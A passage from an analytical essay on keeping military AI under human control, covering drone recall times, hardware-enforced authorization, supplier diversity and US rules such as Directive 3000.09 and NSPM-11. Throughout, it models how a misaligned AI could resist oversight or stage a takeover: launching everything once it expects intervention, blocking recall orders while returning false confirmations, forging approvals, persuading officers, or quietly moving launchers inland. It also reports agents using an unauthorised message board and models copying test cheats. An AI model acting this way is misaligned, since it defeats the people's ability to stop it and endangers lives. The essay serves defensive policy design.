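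As with the scout missions, somebody has to examine the whole sequence as well as each step, a point Burak Oktenli also makes in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Whoever does this needs evidence that was not selected by the model. Damage reporting is probably the easiest job to take away from the model, because a delay after a strike usually does less harm than a delay before one.

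### Ten minutes or twelve hours

Once people discover that an AI is misusing its authority, the harm it can still do depends on how fast it acts and how long they take to stop it:

harm after the decision to stop ≈ harmful actions per hour × recall time in hours

Suppose the coastal command's AI is launching strike drones at the wrong targets, and the commander orders it to stop. The table shows how many more of its 400 drones the AI could launch.

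| Launch rate | Recall takes ten minutes | Recall takes twelve hours |
|---|---|---|
| 40 an hour | 7 | All 400, the last after ten hours |
| 400 an hour | 67 | All 400, the last after one hour |

At the slower rate, a quick recall saves nearly the whole stock, and a twelve-hour recall saves none of it. But the AI partly controls the rate, and if it expects people to intervene, it has good reason to launch everything at once. A physical limit of 40 launches an hour, built into the launchers, would protect the command even if nobody could shorten the recall time, but it would also slow the defence against a real invasion.

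A slow recall matters much less when the AI acts slowly. An AI that moves one launch truck a night can move only one more during a twelve-hour recall. A commander could sensibly let it plan truck movements with a daily review, but require a shutoff switch that works within minutes for anything that launches weapons.

Stopping the launchers doesn't stop the drones already in the air. If strike drones fly at 150 kilometres an hour, a 300-kilometre flight takes two hours. At 40 launches an hour, up to 80 drones are on their way when the commander decides to stop. If the order reaches the launchers in ten minutes but can't reach the drones, about 87 drones will hit something.

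The formula needs care with real figures, because many of an AI's actions achieve nothing. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the attack on its systems, and Fortune (2026) quotes its finding that most of them "failed" and "went nowhere". The rest were enough to get the agents in. Counting every action would exaggerate the harm per hour, but counting only the visible successes could miss the failed attempts that made them possible.

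People also have to notice the problem before they can start a recall, and this can take far longer than the recall itself. An OpenAI team saw agents using the unauthorised message board in late May, but the company began stopping the relevant tests more than seven weeks later, on 19 July, after a security alert. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A military could adopt a similar rule in peacetime, but in battle an enemy could exploit it by triggering false alerts.

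Even a short delay can matter when machines move fast. Reuters reporter Jeans describes a Navy test in which a drone boat stalled. While officials were still trying to fix a software glitch, another boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water.

Institutions can delay the removal of an AI system longer than any radio link would. In *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, Olson (2026) expected that removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems would take months, even though the president had ordered it and nobody had to reach a drone in flight.

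### Who carries the order to stop?

An order to stop a drone works only if the drone receives it. DIU wants operators to be able to see when a drone is out of radio reach, but they still can't call it back then. The drone follows its default behavior instead. When Starlink failed, the Navy's boats drifted, which ruined a test but hurt nobody. If the boats had been armed and set to continue their last mission, the same outage would have left people unable to stop them.

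Whoever runs the channel that carries a recall order has some control over whether it arrives. Elon Musk switched off Starlink access for Ukrainian troops who were trying to retake territory, according to a Reuters report published by Marine Link. A company that can disconnect an army's drones can also stop a recall order from reaching them. The Pentagon says it uses several resilient systems for its broad network, which should help with outages, but only if each drone can receive orders over more than one of them. An AI that manages the radio network could do more harm than an outage by blocking the commander's order and returning a false confirmation.

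In the Modern War Institute essay, Oktenli proposes enforcing the commander's authority through a mechanism outside the AI, ideally anchored in hardware that the AI doesn't control. The AI could take an action only if this mechanism allowed it. Before a serious and irreversible action, the system would have to wait for a set time and abort if no authorization came. It could still move a scout or collect more data by itself, because those actions are easier to reverse.

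Oktenli is mostly concerned with enemies who trick a model into thinking that an attack is authorized. The same design would also work against a model with aims of its own, since neither the model's reasoning nor any hidden goal would change the lock on the launcher. The design would fail if the AI could forge the authorization or persuade an officer to send it.

A second essay by Oktenli for the Modern War Institute deals with how a weapon should regain a permission after losing it. If jamming cuts a drone's radio link and satellite navigation, the drone should stop looking for targets. But if the link then returns for two seconds and the drone's software restores full permission at once, an enemy could switch a jammer on and off to control when the drone may fire. Oktenli wants weapons to lose permissions immediately and regain them slowly, after a sustained period of good data, independent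 confirmation, new approval from an operator or some combination of these.

One objection is that enemies would jam signals constantly to create safe areas for themselves. Oktenli answers that a weapon could lose permission to attack but still be allowed to navigate, watch, relay data or fly home. Some weapons could also keep attacking certain targets if several of their own sensors agreed. This compromise is reasonable, but it brings back part of the original problem because those weapons would keep firing when nobody could call them off.

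The coastal command could limit how long a recall takes by making every permission expire. If a strike drone needed a new approval every ten minutes, it could fly for at most ten minutes after people stopped sending them. A two-hour flight would need 12 approvals, including the one at launch. If each had an independent 95% chance of getting through, only 54% of drones would reach their targets (0.95¹²). With hourly approvals, 90% would (0.95²), but a recall could take an hour. Commanders under heavy jamming would be tempted to lengthen the interval, probably when they understood least about what the drones were doing.

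Weapons that stop by default could also help a takeover. Plotters have to keep loyal forces from intervening, and an AI that controlled the approvals these weapons need to keep operating could stop those forces by withholding approval. The approvals therefore need a separate channel that the AI can't block, and some units should be able to fight without them, as soldiers with rifles already can.

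### Does it help to buy from several suppliers?

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one provider and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. The Pentagon has moved towards having more suppliers for its own reasons. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks (Breaking Defense, 2026), with the stated aim of avoiding "vendor lock" (PYMNTS). The eight are less varied than they appear, because Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly rent out computing power, and Nvidia backs Reflection, another company on the list.

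Suppose the 1,000 machines come from five suppliers, 200 from each, and each supplier's model has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. An average of one machine a day still fails. The chance that all 1,000 fail together falls from one in a thousand to one in a thousand trillion (0.001⁵), but the chance that at least one supplier's machines all fail rises to about one in 200.

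If one supplier's 200 machines could seize the capital before anyone stopped them, having five suppliers would create five opportunities for a takeover instead of one. Using several suppliers protects people only if each supplier's share is too small to win and the remaining forces are able and willing to fight it.

The suppliers' models also have to fail for different reasons. If a tenth of each model's failures came from a cause that all five shared, such as the same false document in their training data, all 1,000 machines would fail together on about one day in 10,000. That is a tenth as often as with a single supplier, but far more often than one day in a thousand trillion.

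Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers, so this problem may get worse as a military buys better models.

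*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If their errors were equally large, averaging three forecasts with that correlation would reduce the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Spiro suggests that shared training data and similar training methods and designs may be causes. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models tested are also now old.

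Mistakes about facts may not be a good guide to misalignment, though. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat, whereas every OpenAI model tested cheated more after seeing one. These models probably read much of the same text, so later training seems to make a real difference. But a buyer can't assume that one company's models are always safer. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

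Politics can also narrow the choice of suppliers. The May agreements left out Anthropic because of a dispute over safety restrictions (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). For the most sensitive jobs, the military may have very few suppliers to choose from because some companies decline the work, as Google did when it withdrew from the drone swarm contest.

More suppliers also mean more models to test, more software to connect and more companies with access to classified networks. PYMNTS reports that the Pentagon has cut the time to approve an AI system for classified use from 18 months or more to less than three months. Some of the time it cut was probably wasted, but a military that reviews eight suppliers in a hurry may understand each of them less well than it would understand one. But having a second supplier ready to take over makes it much easier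 to remove the first, as the Pentagon's trouble with Claude suggests.

A command with only two good suppliers may gain more by using one model to check the other than by dividing the fleet between them. Anderson likewise recommends monitoring a group of agents with an AI from a different family of models. In the coastal command, one model could direct the drones. The second could receive their video by a separate route, write the damage reports and stop launches, but not order them. A takeover would then need both models to go wrong in compatible ways, whereas in a divided fleet either model could start one alone. The second model could still do harm by stopping launches during a real invasion, so an officer would need the power to overrule it.

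## Do present rules restrict the kinds of authority that matter?

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, deals mostly with who or what selects the target of an attack. It wouldn't require the coastal command to check one model with another, and it wouldn't limit how many drones either model could direct. The Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012, and the latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

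The directive defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a type of tank does not. A Harpy that dives onto whichever radar it finds is therefore autonomous, while a strike drone that flies to a boat an officer has chosen is semi-autonomous.

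Both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that in 2016 American diplomats at the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. The weapon must also complete each attack within a period and area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request an operator's input.

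Three senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces start using it. The Pentagon's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Supervised weapons that fire only at equipment are also exempt if they defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, or if they defend crewless vehicles and vessels. Exempt weapons still need testing and ordinary approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

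The order that lets six air-defence batteries fire at night would probably fall under the exemption for local defence, while a gun that chose its own targets among the people in a marked street would need the full review. This distinction is sensible because permission to shoot at people would be far more useful in a takeover. The exemption for crewless vehicles is less reassuring, since it could give an AI weapons that protect its other weapons, even if no senior official had reviewed the combination.

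### Must a human be in the loop?

The directive does not say that a human must always be in the loop, though many people believe it does, including a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026. The senior review exists so that officials can approve weapons that select targets by themselves. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). A year later, the department's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, told a symposium that it was no longer possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

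Practice may be stricter than the written rules. Just Security found no reports that the United States had authorised any fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, although the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so. Anduril's Altius drones can apparently carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack.

In such cases the human is in the loop because of a policy that somebody could change without changing the drone. The directive classifies weapons largely by how people intend to use them. A drone that is technically able to choose targets can therefore avoid senior review if its owners intend to choose the targets themselves. A misaligned AI could still exploit that ability, as the crew at Malmstrom could have exploited theirs. The directive requires protection against tampering in proportion to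 the harm that unauthorised use could cause, but its drafters were thinking mainly of enemies and accidents.

### The revision due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide. It may have issued a revision without publishing it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the department discloses little about how it applies the directive, and the memorandum also orders a classified annex.

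The memorandum tells the security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires every AI system they adopt to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it. That duty covers advisers, orchestrators and network agents as well as weapons, so it is much broader than Directive 3000.09. However, the memorandum doesn't set a recall time or a limit on how many units one system may direct, so an agency could claim to comply while keeping very little control.

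Reports in summer 2026 of a secret change to American targeting policy concern a different document and appear to come from a single Bloomberg story. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April, citing internal documents seen by Bloomberg, though internal documents aren't necessarily classified. A Chinese-language account from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), adds that people still initiate actions under the current rules, but that the doctrine foresees a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff confirmed the revision and said it resulted from several years of study.

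If these second-hand accounts are accurate, the doctrine could matter more for a takeover than a new definition of autonomous weapons. An AI that initiates an action chooses when it happens, even if a person can still stop it. But a doctrine that predicts such systems does not yet authorize any of them to act.

Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the 90-day deadline in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth. He warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could therefore have reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a system that the military had deployed too quickly. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would prevent this, whether it had briefed allies, and who was working on civilian harm. He also asked about AI targeting recommendations,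 which the directive barely covers. None of his six questions concerned how much force one AI may direct.

Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, worried less about the revision and told NOTUS that the military would put reliability first. That priority is a good reason to expect the military to reject weapons that often fail, but it offers less protection against a misaligned AI that behaves well while it waits for an opportunity to act against its operators.

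### What Congress has drafted

Congress's annual defence authorisation bill could turn parts of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the drafts for 2027 that the two armed services committees completed in early June. The Senate draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but explain it in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

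The Senate draft would also forbid the use of AI to decide on launching a nuclear weapon, but not the use of AI to select nuclear targets. According to NOTUS, it would forbid planning attacks with AI unless people exercised appropriate judgment. This is one of the few provisions that would apply to an advisory system such as Maven, but the draft doesn't explain what that judgment would involve. The shorter House draft would require the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, and leave most of the details to the department.

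These are the committees' June texts, and later negotiations may have changed them. Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would finally pass. The Senate draft would also require a command for robotics and autonomous systems, a matter still open at the end of November. According to the Pentagon memo obtained by Vincent, the department planned to hold talks with Congress by 31 December about the powers of such a command.

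Even if the Senate provisions became law, they would need enforcing, and the draft gives much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department proposed to cut by two thirds. Records of why a drone chose a target would help investigators after a bad strike, but they would be less useful for catching an AI that moved launch trucks towards the capital, because the AI wouldn't yet have chosen a target.

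### Limits set by a supplier

A company can also restrict what a military does with its AI. Anthropic prohibited the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Liang reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed both restrictions, and that in February and March the Pentagon took unprecedented coercive steps against the company.

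Anthropic's limits would have changed little for most kinds of authority. They did not keep Claude out of Maven during the Iran war. Nothing reported about the dispute suggests that Anthropic objected to an AI directing unarmed scouts for weeks or correcting records across a command network. Its limit on weapons, like the directive's definition, applied roughly at the point where a system selects a target without a person.

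A supplier's limits also last only as long as the military needs that supplier, and the Pentagon soon turned to Anthropic's competitors. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that companies have difficulty checking how a government uses their models, because contracts often forbid them to keep any of the data.

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The requirement that companies be unable to disable these systems could make a takeover easier or harder. If the military's own officers were locked out of a misaligned AI, its developer might be the only party able to shut it down, and the rule would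 remove that possibility. But a company's ability to disable a system could also be misused, including by a misaligned AI that the company used internally. The White House also forbids suppliers to make significant changes to a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which would make it harder to hide a secret loyalty in an update.

### Weapons, planners and networks

The table compares these rules with the four kinds of authority.

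| Rule | Advisory use | Standing engagement authority | Persistent tasking | Network-wide command access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Covers advice only as part of a weapon system | Requires testing, and senior review unless exempt | Covers armed platforms without a cap; excludes unarmed ones | Requires cybersecurity for weapons; excludes hacking agents |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | General duty of control | General duty of control; orders a new directive | General duty of control | General duty of control |
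| Senate draft (June 2026) | Requires human judgment in planning attacks | Requires supervision, a way to stop and records | Same rules for armed systems; no reported cap | No specific limit reported |
| Anthropic's limits | Barred domestic mass surveillance | Barred fully autonomous weapons | No reported limit if people select targets | No reported limit except on surveillance |

The most detailed rules cover standing engagement authority. This supports the criticism that American rules govern weapons and the decision to fire but leave planning agents, orchestrators and network permissions largely uncovered. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, hacking software and anything that isn't a weapon system. It would not cover an AI that ran the coastal command's 200 scouts for a year or one that managed fuel deliveries.

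Present rules cover armed drones, but an AI orchestrator could do a great deal with them before it needed senior review. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows software to find and identify possible targets, rank selected targets and decide when to fire, provided an operator decides which targets to attack. An AI could therefore choose the hour of an attack, the launch site and the officer who receives each request for approval, and the drones would still count as semi-autonomous.

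The directive also barely addresses reach and duration. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. An increase in the number of weapons isn't on that list, so buying 999 more drones of an approved type wouldn't by itself require a new review. The limits on time and place apply to each attack, not to how long an AI keeps its authority. They also depend on what the commander intended, so a commander who wants the AI to run the fleet until further notice can satisfy them.

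The criticism goes too far if it implies that present rules cover no orchestrators. Software that selected targets for armed drones without an operator would make them an autonomous weapon on any natural reading of the rules. The Department of Defense would then have to test the whole system, including for unexpected behaviour that emerges only in use, and monitor it after deployment.

The unclear cases are in between. Just Security is unsure where AI agents that plan operations would fall, and expects future autonomy to lie more in networks of linked machines than in any single weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon in its own right. That definition would cover many orchestrators and perhaps parts of Maven, but not an AI that moves launchers or closes officers' accounts.

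### Do other rules fill the gap?

Defenders of the present system could reply that Directive 3000.09 was meant to be only one of several controls. Cybersecurity approval governs what software can reach on a network, and ordinary command law governs the officers who use that software.

The first half of this reply is somewhat persuasive. A security assessment exposed the unrestricted access in the Army's NGC2 prototype. If each AI account could access only what its job required, the coastal command's repair adviser could not access the launch schedule. More such rules may follow, since NSPM-11 also ordered a policy for governing AI in national security systems and common security practices for AI. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that separate guidance on what the Pentagon calls "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September.

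Security approval mainly protects a network from intruders and from users who exceed their permissions. It doesn't cover whether the permissions themselves are too broad for one AI. An orchestrator allowed to move every launch truck can move them all inland without exceeding its permissions.

Command law applies to officers whatever tool they use, so it still applies when that tool is an unarmed AI. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a succession of *individuals*, which suggests that a person must be responsible for every order an AI sends. Officers who know they will answer for an AI's orders have a good reason to supervise it.

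Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Responsibility can also be hard to assign. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a drone saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for each tank separately, and whether the commander would be responsible if they broke the law while doing it. A court martial would also come too late to stop a takeover, and it could punish the officer but not deter the AI.

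The gaps in the table are in American rules, and other countries' rules may not have them. Britain's wording is "appropriate human oversight", according to a comparison on The Cove, an Australian Army website. That wording sets no limit on numbers either, but it is too short to tell us much about the detailed rules behind it.

### Limiting how much one AI can direct

Some proposals deal with reach directly. Forethought suggests limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command, requiring several parties to authorise its use, and restricting where weapons can operate. It recommends putting these rules in law because the Pentagon could withdraw Directive 3000.09 at any time. The proposals mainly target leaders who might turn autonomous weapons on domestic opponents, so they would need some changes to work against a misaligned AI.

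The clearest example is a cap on how many weapons each person may control. Suppose no officer in the coastal command may control more than 40 strike drones, so ten officers share its 400. If all ten use the same AI to plan and direct their drones, nobody exceeds the cap, but the AI directs all 400. To prevent this, the rule would have to limit drones per model as well as per officer, with all copies of a model counted together.

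A cap would also conflict with the Pentagon's plans for orchestrators. Forethought accepts that rules may slow adoption, and prefers safeguards that barely reduce military strength. The coastal command might therefore cap only the strike drones that are ready to launch, and let several officers jointly raise the cap during an invasion. Scouts would remain uncapped, though they could also help a takeover.

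Requiring approval from several people can be a weaker safeguard than it looks. Suppose an AI asks to move launchers inland, and each officer has an independent 80% chance of believing its reasons. The table shows how often the AI would get approval under different rules, if every officer is available.

| Rule for approving the move | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| One officer must agree | 80% |
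| Two named officers must both agree | 64% (0.8²) |
| Any two of three officers must agree | 90% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³) |
| All three officers must agree | 51% (0.8³) |

The third rule is easier to get past than a single officer, because the AI can succeed even if one officer refuses. But a command may want this kind of rule because officers sleep, travel and get hurt. If each of the three is available 90% of the time, all three are available only 73% of the time, but at least two are available 97% of the time. A better rule would require two approvals and let any refusal block the move, so that the command could still act when one officer was unavailable.

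These approvals should cover more than attacks, because moving launchers, closing a commander's account or extending an AI's permissions could each matter more to a takeover than a single strike. For network access, Forethought also recommends complete logs of how the government uses AI, with automatic alerts to an outside body such as a congressional committee. These logs and alerts would help with slow preparations such as the nightly truck movements, but probably not with orders that machines carry out within minutes.

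The directive requires an attack to stay within the area its commander intended, whereas *geofencing* would prevent a machine from operating outside an area that somebody has marked in advance. If the strike drones could not fly more than 50 kilometres inland, the AI would gain nothing by moving their trucks closer to the capital. Something outside the AI's control would have to enforce the fence, as Oktenli proposes for other permissions, and the fence would have to work even when an enemy jams or falsifies satellite navigation. People would also need to move the fence quickly if an invading army got past the coast, so the command would have to decide in peacetime who may do that and how to send the order without going through the AI.
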